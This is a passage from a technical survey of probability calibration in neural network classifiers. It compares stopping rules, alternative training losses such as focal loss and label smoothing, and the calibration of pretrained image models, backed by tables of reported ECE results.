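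When the classifier's logit is z, the true probability of the positive class is σ(az/s). The classifier is calibrated if s = a and overconfident if s is larger. Its error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its refinement error also depends only on a. For example, a classifier with a = 3 and s = 6 misclassifies 6.7% of examples, and its logits are twice as large as they should be. Dividing the logits by a temperature of s/a = 2 calibrates it perfectly without changing the refinement error.

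Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights rather than the number of epochs. A weaker penalty allows larger weights, much as longer training does. The similarity is only approximate, however. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems, the weights from a given amount of training and those from a matching penalty differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor of at most about 3.4.

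The penalty that gives the best direction may not also give the right length. In an example with half as many dimensions as cases and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowered cross-entropy by 2%. Under other conditions, it lowered cross-entropy by up to 25%.

The order of the two minimums depended on the data. If most input features were about equally informative, calibration error was usually lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error, which matches the image networks. If only a few features were informative, the order was reversed, and a classifier chosen for its refinement error would be underconfident because its weights would still be too small. So even linear classifiers don't always reach their lowest calibration error before their lowest refinement error.

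### Early models in image classification and fine-tuning

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration worsened late in training in both image classifiers and language models. They fine-tuned the language models, meaning that they trained existing models further, to answer multiple-choice questions. The confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. They give these figures for SciQ, a set of science questions:

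| Model | Early accuracy | Early ECE | Later accuracy | Later ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 2.82% | 93.4% | 6.33% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% | 2.37% | 96.7% | 3.14% |

The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so Llama's accuracy gain amounts to four questions, but its ECE more than doubled. Qwen answered 14 more questions correctly, and its ECE rose by less than one percentage point, a change that could be due to chance.

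On harder questions, the final models could be very overconfident. After fine-tuning on 1,119 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Llama had an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2% on the test questions. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 98.5%.

Xie and colleagues compared a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at epochs 40, 60 and 200. The ECE was highest at epoch 40, when accuracy was lowest, and lowest at epoch 60. By epoch 200 the network was more accurate but worse calibrated than at epoch 60. They cut the learning rate for the first time at epoch 60, so the good calibration there may be due as much to the learning rate as to the amount of training.

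In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern also depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. A small network they trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimizer, became almost perfectly calibrated on its training images but remained badly overconfident on test images.

Xie and colleagues use the early model to calibrate the final one. They save it, restart training, and add a penalty when the new model's probabilities move away from the saved model's. A second penalty uses the saved model's internal features: it compares each case with the average features of every class, so that a case lying between two classes gets a less certain target. To check that the timing matters, they also tried a late model as the reference. These are the ECEs:

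| Model and data | Accuracy, standard training | ECE, standard training | ECE, early reference | ECE, late reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 3.36% | 0.54% | 2.14% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 9.19% | 1.28% | 6.24% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.5% | 5.54% | 1.38% | 3.63% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.24% | 3.60% | 9.71% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.54% | 1.67% | 6.64% |
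| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 93.4% | 6.42% | 2.19% | 5.11% |

With the early reference, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard training. The late reference gave a much higher ECE on every data set, which is good evidence that the early probabilities contain information that later training removes. Whether anyone needs the method is less clear, because Xie and colleagues did not compare it with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, Berta and colleagues got an ECE of 1.6% by choosing the epoch well and applying temperature scaling, although with different networks.

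### Three stopping rules

| Epoch chosen by | Typical timing | Calibration without recalibration | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | early | moderate error possible | small error, but refinement often incomplete |
| Lowest refinement error | later | often overconfident on images | small error, usually the lowest loss |
| Fewest validation errors | late | often very overconfident on images | usually small error, but a less reliable loss |

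Selecting the epoch with the lowest validation loss is the only rule here that limits calibration error without recalibration. If calibration error rises sharply, the loss rises too, so a different epoch is selected. But the selected epoch can still have some calibration error, offset by better refinement, as at epoch 50 in the invented example.

Choosing the epoch with the fewest validation errors ignores confidence, so logits can grow without affecting the choice as long as the predicted classes stay the same. The error count is also coarse, because a few examples in a small validation set can determine which epoch is chosen.

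Refinement error excludes overconfidence by design, so this rule only makes sense when recalibration follows. In the invented example, the rule chooses epoch 100, where the loss without recalibration is 0.26, compared with 0.23 at epoch 50. Networks chosen this way would therefore look poorly calibrated in a study that measures calibration before temperature scaling, but might look well calibrated in one that measures it afterwards.

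It also matters whether the rule ends training or only chooses among saved epochs. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 26 tabular data sets and two image collections, using accuracy and similar measures. When every epoch was available, choosing by the measure of interest often worked as well as choosing by a loss, or better. When training ended after a set number of epochs without improvement, choosing by that measure could do worse. Berta and colleagues always trained for the full number of epochs, whereas someone who stops as soon as the validation loss rises may never reach the epoch with the lowest refinement error.

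*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses stopping rules to explain why language models that have only learned to predict text are consistently well calibrated, while the calibration of image classifiers varies. It argues that developers of language models watch the validation loss and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often train for longer. The training curves support this account of overconfident image classifiers. But stopping at the lowest validation loss does not guarantee good calibration, because that loss is the lowest only among the versions of the network that training produced, and a rescaled version may have a lower one. Liu and colleagues stopped their rainfall network at its lowest validation loss, and Platt scaling still reduced its Brier score from 0.206 to 0.195.

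## What changing the training loss does

Changing the training loss is another way to limit overconfidence. Cross-entropy is lowest when a network outputs the true probabilities, but a network that overfits with it becomes overconfident on new cases. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all push outputs away from 0 and 1, and networks trained with them often have a much lower ECE on test data. Temperature scaling lowers ECE about as much for a network trained with cross-entropy, so researchers disagree about whether these methods still help after recalibration. The evidence mostly suggests that label smoothing does not, and it is mixed for focal loss.

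### Where each loss is lowest

Suppose a case has a 0.8 probability of being positive. Cross-entropy and squared loss are proper losses, so the expected value of each is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.8.

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but replaces the label y with (1 − α)y + α/K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 0.95 and a label of 0 becomes 0.05. If the original label is 1 with probability p, the average target is t = (1 − α)p + α/2. The expected loss of an output v is −t log v − (1 − t) log(1 − v), which is lowest at v = t. For p = 0.8, the best output is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77. Some versions spread α over the wrong classes only, which gives 0.74 for the same α.

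Focal loss, which researchers first developed for object detection, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the true label's probability grows. It is −(1 − v)^γ log v for a positive case and −v^γ log(1 − v) for a negative one, so the expected loss is

−p(1 − v)^γ log v − (1 − p)v^γ log(1 − v).

Setting its derivative to zero and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = (v/(1 − v))^γ · [v − γ(1 − v) log(1 − v)] / [(1 − v) − γv log v].

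With γ = 0, this reduces to v = p, as it should for cross-entropy. With γ = 2 and p = 0.8, the right-hand side must equal 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives v ≈ 0.63.

| Loss | Value for a positive case | Best output, p = 0.8 | Best output, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log v | 0.80 | 1 |
| Squared loss | (1 − v)² | 0.80 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | −0.95 log v − 0.05 log(1 − v) | 0.77 | 0.95 |
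| Focal loss, γ = 1 | −(1 − v) log v | 0.69 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − v)² log v | 0.63 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | −(1 − v)³ log v | 0.59 | 1 |

Neither alternative loss moves the best output across 0.5, so the predicted class stays the same. Both distortions can also be reversed in principle, because each true probability has a different best output.

Mixup changes the training cases by blending two inputs into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and giving the blend the label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Cross-entropy on this blend is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network's output matches the target, so a confidence near 1 increases the loss. A parameter α controls the mixing. Values near 0 leave most images almost unblended, and α = 1 makes every λ equally likely.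 Because test images are not blends, no general formula gives the output that mixup leads to when the true probability is 0.8.

### Results before recalibration

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with ordinary training and with temperature scaling. They set the amount of smoothing, α, to 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on the other two tasks. For translation, they measured the calibration of next-word predictions.

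| Task | Network | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Label smoothing removed at least half of the ECE on every task, but temperature scaling removed slightly more. In translation, the network trained with smoothing produced better-scoring translations but had a higher cross-entropy than the network trained without it at every temperature tested.

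In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested mixup on four small image datasets, ImageNet and three text datasets. Mixup generally lowered ECE, and α between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best. To separate the effects of blended inputs and blended labels, they also trained networks on blended images with only the label of whichever image had the larger share. This did not give the same calibration benefit, so the softer, blended labels matter. In runs of 1,000 epochs, the ECE of networks trained with mixup did not trend upwards.

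These methods can lower confidence too much, leaving a network underconfident. An 18-layer ResNet that Thulasidasan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 2.3% with ordinary training. Mixup with α = 0.4 lowered it to 1.9%, but α = 1 raised it to 10%, and label smoothing of 0.1 raised it to 8.9%. The smoothed targets gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, while the network was right on 95.5% of test images. Because these methods lower confidence, they would probably worsen the calibration of recent image models that are already underconfident.

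Mukhoti and colleagues compared six losses on eleven combinations of network and data set. They used γ = 3 for focal loss and a smoothing factor of 0.05 for label smoothing, and chose each temperature to minimize ECE on the validation set. Each cell below gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
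| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% / 1.4% | 1.8% / 1.1% | 3.0% / 1.7% | 1.5% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% / 3.4% | 6.5% / 3.6% | 7.8% / 4.0% | 5.1% / 2.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% / 5.5% | 4.4% / 4.1% | 15.2% / 6.5% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| SST (two classes), TreeLSTM | 7.4% / 2.6% | 9.0% / 2.8% | 4.8% / 4.1% | 16.1% / 1.8% |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the eleven combinations. The exception was SST, the only task with two classes, where focal loss more than doubled the ECE.

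Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether early stopping could achieve the same thing. They selected epochs by validation ECE, loss or accuracy, and focal loss gave a lower test error and a lower ECE than cross-entropy under each rule. Selecting by ECE improved the cross-entropy network's calibration, but the network made many more errors.

### Why an improper loss can help on new data

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain the focal loss results by splitting the loss into a function h and a proper loss. For a network output v, h(v) is the true probability at which v minimizes the expected focal loss. When γ = 2, for example, h(0.63) ≈ 0.8, so the best output for a true probability of 0.8 is about 0.63. They proved that the focal loss of v equals the proper loss of h(v). Training with focal loss is therefore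 the same as training a hidden predictor u = h(v) with a proper loss and then reporting v, which is always less confident than u.

With two classes, h differs from temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85 by less than 0.001 in probability. For γ = 2, the reported logits are therefore the hidden ones divided by about 2.75. If the hidden predictor is the invented network from earlier, with logits of size 6 and 90% accuracy on new cases, the pull towards one half cancels its overconfidence by lowering the reported confidence from 0.998 to 0.90.

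The two effects cancel well only if they are the same size. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, and that the usual values of γ correspond to a built-in temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, so the product is about 1. On SST the effects were far from equal. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of only 1.8, while the two-class formula with γ = 3 gives a built-in temperature of 1/3.7. Multiplying these gives a predicted temperature of about 0.49 for the focal loss network. This is close to the best temperature Mukhoti and colleagues found, 0.5, though one task can't confirm the theory.

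On photographs, where each training image has a single label, focal loss is still lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1, but it pushes the network toward 1 much more weakly than cross-entropy does once the probability is high. Mukhoti and colleagues derived a formula for how strongly each training case pulls on the last layer's weights. When the correct class has a probability of 0.9, the formula gives focal loss with γ = 3 about 0.4% of the pull of cross-entropy.

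Proper losses can also have this effect. Squared loss is proper, and it lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 17.5% to 6.5%. This may be because its gradient is much smaller than cross-entropy's when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the logit is 18% as large at a probability of 0.9, and 2% as large at 0.99. The location of a loss's minimum is therefore a poor guide to how a network that can memorize its training data will behave on new data.

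### The dispute over recalibrated networks

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that these losses make networks better calibrated but harder to recalibrate. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image sets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, with five runs each. These are the ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
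|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0% / 0.7% | 1.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% / 1.0% | 2.7% / 2.5% | 3.0% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% / 1.4% | 2.3% / 1.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% / 3.1% | 5.9% / 5.2% | 3.8% / 3.8% |

Cross-entropy gave the worst calibration of the three losses on every data set before scaling, but the best or tied for best afterwards. A third alternative to cross-entropy, which penalizes large logits, beat it after scaling only on the 20 Newsgroups data set.

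They attribute this to the alternatives erasing differences between easy and hard cases. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, and they treated images learned late as hard. With cross-entropy, the largest logits varied widely and partly reflected this difficulty. Label smoothing squeezed them into a narrow range with little difference between easy and hard images, and adjusting the temperature cannot restore the lost difference.

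Müller and colleagues had already found signs of this loss. They trained small networks to imitate the probabilities of a larger one, a method called distillation. On handwritten digits, a large network trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%). But a small network made more errors when it imitated the large network trained with label smoothing than when it imitated the other (0.91% against 0.74%).

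The case against label smoothing is strong, because it also holds in data from researchers who favoured other methods. In the full results of Mukhoti and colleagues, label smoothing had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of eleven combinations before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in all eleven afterwards. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4, an image network, with different amounts of smoothing and tested it on corrupted ImageNet images. Training with some smoothing looked best before temperature scaling, but training without it looked best afterwards. Part of the problem may be that temperature scaling is the wrong correction for smoothed outputs. In the two-class example, it would have to turn 0.77 into 0.8 and 0.95 into 1. The first change takes a temperature of 0.87, but no positive temperature can make the second.

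For focal loss the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data before recalibration. This flatters the alternatives before scaling, but may handicap them afterwards, when a weaker setting might be better. On CIFAR-100 they used γ = 5, which also lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.4%. Komisarenko and Kull trained 50-layer ResNets with five random seeds and got different results after temperature scaling:

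| Data | Loss | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| | focal, γ = 3 | 94.3% | 0.19 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 77.6% | 0.88 | 3.0% |
| | focal, γ = 3 | 77.3% | 0.81 | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | cross-entropy | 49.9% | 2.21 | 5.6% |
| | focal, γ = 3 | 51.6% | 2.04 | 2.2% |

Focal loss helped on the two harder data sets and did slightly worse on CIFAR-10. One difference from Wang and colleagues is that temperature scaling left more error in Komisarenko and Kull's cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100, 3.0% compared with 1.4% in Wang and colleagues' ResNet. An error of 1.4% is close to what chance alone would produce, so focal loss had almost nothing to improve in that ResNet.

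A better recalibration function can remove some of that remainder without changing the training. Komisarenko and Kull combined temperature scaling with the map h and fitted both to the trained cross-entropy networks. This lowered the ECE from 3.0% to 2.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.6% to 3.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both values were still higher than those of the focal loss networks.

Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that does the opposite of focal loss by giving extra weight to confident cases. It made most networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling their ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than with cross-entropy.

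### Penalties for miscalibration

A more direct approach is to add the calibration error itself to the loss. Ordinary binned ECE is unsuitable because its bins have hard edges, and training requires a measure that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) use two penalties. The first is a version of ECE in which every prediction belongs partly to every bin, with most of its weight in the nearest bins. The second, S-AvUC, is higher when the network is uncertain about correct answers or certain about wrong ones. They added each penalty to cross-entropy, squared loss or focal loss, and averaged the results over ten runs. They report ECE as the square root of the average squared gap, so their values can't be compared with those above.

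| Data | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 95.5% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| | focal + soft bins | 95.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 78.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| | focal | 78.3% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| | focal + S-AvUC | 78.1% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | cross-entropy | 75.8% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| | cross-entropy + S-AvUC | 75.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

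On CIFAR-100, the penalized network without recalibration was much better calibrated than the recalibrated cross-entropy network. On ImageNet, the two were about equally well calibrated. The comparison favors the penalized networks, though, because the table reports their results at the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy within 1% of the best.

Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of several of these networks. The temperature that minimizes cross-entropy may not minimize ECE. Komisarenko and Kull got a test ECE about 20% lower on average when they chose the temperature by validation ECE instead of cross-entropy. The results of comparisons made after temperature scaling can therefore depend on how the researchers fitted the temperature.

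As with CaPE, a penalty computed on training data has nothing left to correct once the network has memorized that data. Karandikar and colleagues report that interleaved training, a modified schedule, still lowered test ECE in this situation. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) add in *h-calibration* that a network can also overfit the bins, reaching a low calibration error with one set of bins and a high one with another.

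### Learning accuracy and calibration together

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, keep plain cross-entropy and change how fast different parts of the network learn. They treat the final layer as the recalibration function and give it a lower learning rate than the rest, so that the other layers adapt to a slowly changing output. The method needs no separate calibration data and adds only one setting, the final layer's learning rate. They trained 101-layer ResNets from scratch:

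| Data | Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| | with temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| | slower final layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary training | 65.0% | 2.98 | 0.60 |
| | with temperature scaling | 65.0% | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| | slower final layer | 70.5% | 1.08 | 0.41 |

Much of the method's strong CIFAR-100 result reflects higher accuracy, and the baseline was weak. Mukhoti and colleagues reached 76.7% accuracy with a smaller ResNet and ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the method only matched temperature scaling. It did somewhat better on 40 two-class tasks, such as recognizing facial features in photographs of celebrities. Its average cross-entropy on these tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for ordinary training, 0.24 with temperature scaling and 0.35 with label smoothing.

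### What would count as a real gain

A lower ECE before recalibration is weak evidence for a new loss, since fitting a single temperature usually achieves as much. A stronger test is to recalibrate both networks in the same way and compare their cross-entropy or Brier score. The remaining error is refinement error plus any calibration error that the recalibration missed, and a new loss that lowers this sum has improved the probabilities in a way that temperature scaling could not. The new loss should also not reduce accuracy, and researchers should choose its strength on validation data. Focal loss passed this test in Komisarenko and Kull's experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing did not pass it in machine translation.

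Recalibration uses up data that could have gone into training and depends on the quality of the held-out set, as Joo and Chung (2020) point out in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*. Avoiding it by changing the training loss helps less than this suggests, because choosing the strength of the regularization also takes held-out data. Wang and colleagues found that small changes in that strength can raise ECE a lot, and that temperature scaling needs few held-out cases.

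A new loss might also help under distribution shift, where a temperature fitted on the original data may no longer be right. On corrupted CIFAR images, Karandikar and colleagues found that networks trained with focal loss or a calibration penalty had a lower ECE than cross-entropy networks with temperature scaling. The slower final layer did not show a consistent benefit. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training, and a worse Brier score than temperature scaling.

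Better calibration may not help users spot mistakes. A hospital that sends scans with low-confidence predictions to a physician needs the classifier's wrong answers to have lower confidence than its right ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose.

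## Large pretrained image classifiers, 2021 to 2025

Developers first train most recent image classifiers on a very large general collection of images (pretraining), then continue training them on the task they are meant for (fine-tuning). In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the most accurate of these networks were also among the best calibrated on ImageNet. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues tested three newer ones and found them clearly underconfident, with a higher ECE than older, less accurate networks. But after temperature scaling, the newer networks were about as well calibrated as the older ones, so the two studies disagree mainly about average confidence.

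### Seven families of networks

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on 78 altered or newly collected versions of it. A family is one design and training method in several sizes. Their main comparison covers seven:

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional, from 2012 | none |
| BiT | ResNet | large labelled collections |
| SimCLR | ResNet | images without labels |
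| ResNeXt-WSL | variant of ResNet | social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | transformer | large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | multilayer perceptrons | large labelled collections |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | images paired with text |

Convolutional networks, which include all ResNets, detect small local patterns across the image. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. CLIP, the only family here not trained on ImageNet, classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes.

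The researchers fit a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the model's ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 equal-mass bins. Before temperature scaling, BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks from the 2017 study. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy.

The differences between model families were clearer after temperature scaling. At a given accuracy, ViT and MLP-Mixer had a lower ECE than BiT, which had a lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. Scaling also made BiT's calibration similar to that of the 2017 ResNets. Much of BiT's improvement over those ResNets was therefore in average confidence, which fitting a single temperature could also have corrected in 2017.

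### Size, pretraining data and training length

Within most families, the larger models made fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE. Longer pretraining had the same effect. Minderer and colleagues give these figures for a pair of Vision Transformers and a pair of 101-layer BiT networks:

| Network | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, smaller | 19.4% | 0.010 |
| ViT, larger | 11.8% | 0.017 |
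| BiT, shorter pretraining | 23.2% | 0.019 |
| BiT, longer pretraining | 17.6% | 0.028 |

Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because it raises the measured ECE more for less accurate networks. But the differences are small compared with the ECEs of 0.10 and more that Guo and colleagues found for deep networks on CIFAR-100. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception to the pattern, since its larger models were better on both measures.

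The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. The researchers compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, a range they describe as 300-fold (it is closer to 230-fold). After temperature scaling, the ECEs were:

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
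| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

More data made the networks more accurate, especially the larger networks. The amount of training also differed across these three collections, so the researchers ran another experiment, changing either the number of images or the number of training steps while holding the other constant. Again, the number of images had no consistent effect on ECE.

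The three values for the 50-layer network agree, but noise could hide modest differences in the true calibration error. With 400 images in each bin, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.016 by chance, so noise may account for much of the 0.0185. A large effect of pretraining data on this network is still very unlikely.

Since larger models are more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, Minderer and colleagues also asked which a user should prefer. In their comparison, the user rejects a network's least confident answers at a fixed penalty, as a hospital might by sending those scans to a physician. For all the families they tested, the more accurate model had the lower overall penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the answers. But calibration has little effect on this comparison, because when the user rejects the same share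 of answers from both models, the result depends on the order of their confidences, which temperature scaling typically changes very little. Calibration would matter more to a hospital that accepted every answer with a confidence above 0.95.

### Is architecture the cause?

Minderer and colleagues found that neither model size nor pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between model families, and concluded that architecture was probably a major cause. The two best calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, were both non-convolutional.

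This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves out other differences between the families, such as data augmentation, regularization and fine-tuning details. The study's own results also suggest that pretraining affects calibration even when the network design is similar. SimCLR and BiT both use ResNets, but SimCLR, which was pretrained on images without labels, was worse calibrated at the same accuracy, even after temperature scaling.

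Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, made a closer comparison. They argued that comparing ViT with ResNet puts convolutional networks at a disadvantage, because developers usually train Vision Transformers with more advanced methods. They used ConvNeXt instead, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. At the base size, their ConvNeXt and ViT had nearly the same number of parameters and the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5%. They measured ECE with 15 bins, without recalibration:

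| Network | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, trained on labelled images | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| ViT, trained on labelled images | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP training | – | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| ViT, CLIP training | – | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

ConvNeXt had the lower ECE in six of the seven comparisons, so the advantage that non-convolutional networks had in 2021 did not hold against newer convolutional ones. At the base size, the training method affected ECE more than the architecture did. Switching from labelled images to CLIP training raised ConvNeXt's ECE by 0.060, while switching from ConvNeXt to ViT raised ECE by 0.018. The CLIP models were also much less accurate, at about 67%, and overconfident, whereas the others were slightly underconfident.

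The larger CLIP models were trained on about 2 billion images, compared with 400 million for the base models. Their much lower ECE could therefore come from their size, the additional data or both. Vishniakov and colleagues used published models, so they could not control the training data. The table also has no results after temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether ConvNeXt would keep its advantage once average confidence was corrected.

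### Thousands of architectures with the same training

Researchers can isolate the effect of architecture by training many designs in the same way. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports the calibration of 117,702 small convolutional networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection. These networks cover 39,234 designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels. Of the designs, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect, and 32,768 differ in the width of their layers.

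A design that was well calibrated on one data set was often not well calibrated on another. The designs' ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 correlated only slightly with their rankings on CIFAR-100 and not at all with those on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet was negative. If some designs were inherently better calibrated, their rankings should have been similar across data sets. The researchers also fine-tuned 11 transformers on the same data sets and again found little correlation with the reduced ImageNet, although 11 networks are too few to establish much.

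The effect of size also depended on the data set. On CIFAR-10, calibration first worsened as networks grew, then improved. On the reduced ImageNet it kept worsening, with ECE rising from 3% for the narrowest networks to 8% for the widest. These results partly support the 2017 finding that wider networks are worse calibrated, but show that it is not a general rule. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed exceptions because researchers rarely publish results for small networks that perform poorly.

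Accuracy was also inconsistently related to calibration. Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but there was no clear pattern across all the networks.

The researchers also used automatic search to find designs that were both accurate and well calibrated. An evolutionary search for accuracy alone found a network with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ECE of 4.2%. Giving calibration extra weight in the search led to a network with 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.9%. A second search method gave a similar gain, and random search gave none. Temperature scaling had lowered ECE far more on the same images in the 2017 study.

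A network's ECE before temperature scaling barely predicted its ECE afterwards. This is consistent with the two measuring different things, but noise may also be responsible. After scaling, the typical ECE on CIFAR-10 was about five times as high with 500 bins as with few bins. The remaining calibration errors were therefore small compared with the noise at 500 bins, and noise alone can make a ranking look random.

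These networks are far smaller than ViT or ConvNeXt, and the convolutional ones had no pretraining. The benchmark can't rule out an advantage for some large architecture, but it makes it unlikely that ImageNet results alone could establish one.

### Underconfidence in 2025

Hekler and colleagues compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, ResNet, ViT and Swin, another transformer. They used one published version of each. They kept 10% of the ImageNet validation images for recalibration and measured ECE on the rest, with 15 equal-mass bins. The more accurate recent networks had clearly higher ECEs. The paper gives these figures for two of the six:

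| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

The reliability diagrams show that the recent networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 76.8%, more than nine percentage points below its accuracy. The test set had about 45,000 images, so chance could account for only about 0.005 of a network's ECE. The researchers found the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins.

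They conclude that gains in accuracy have made newer networks less well calibrated, contrary to the trend reported in 2021. That is true of the raw probabilities, but after temperature scaling ConvNeXt had a slightly lower ECE than ViT, which reversed their calibration ranking. ConvNeXt was also more accurate. Most of its calibration error came from uniform underconfidence, which is the easiest kind to correct. The remaining ECE difference of 0.005 is too small, and based on too few networks, to show that ConvNeXt is better calibrated in general.

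Temperature scaling barely improved Swin's calibration, which suggests that Swin was overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. Isotonic regression and splines, a method that fits smooth curves, both gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six networks.

### Calibration under distribution shift

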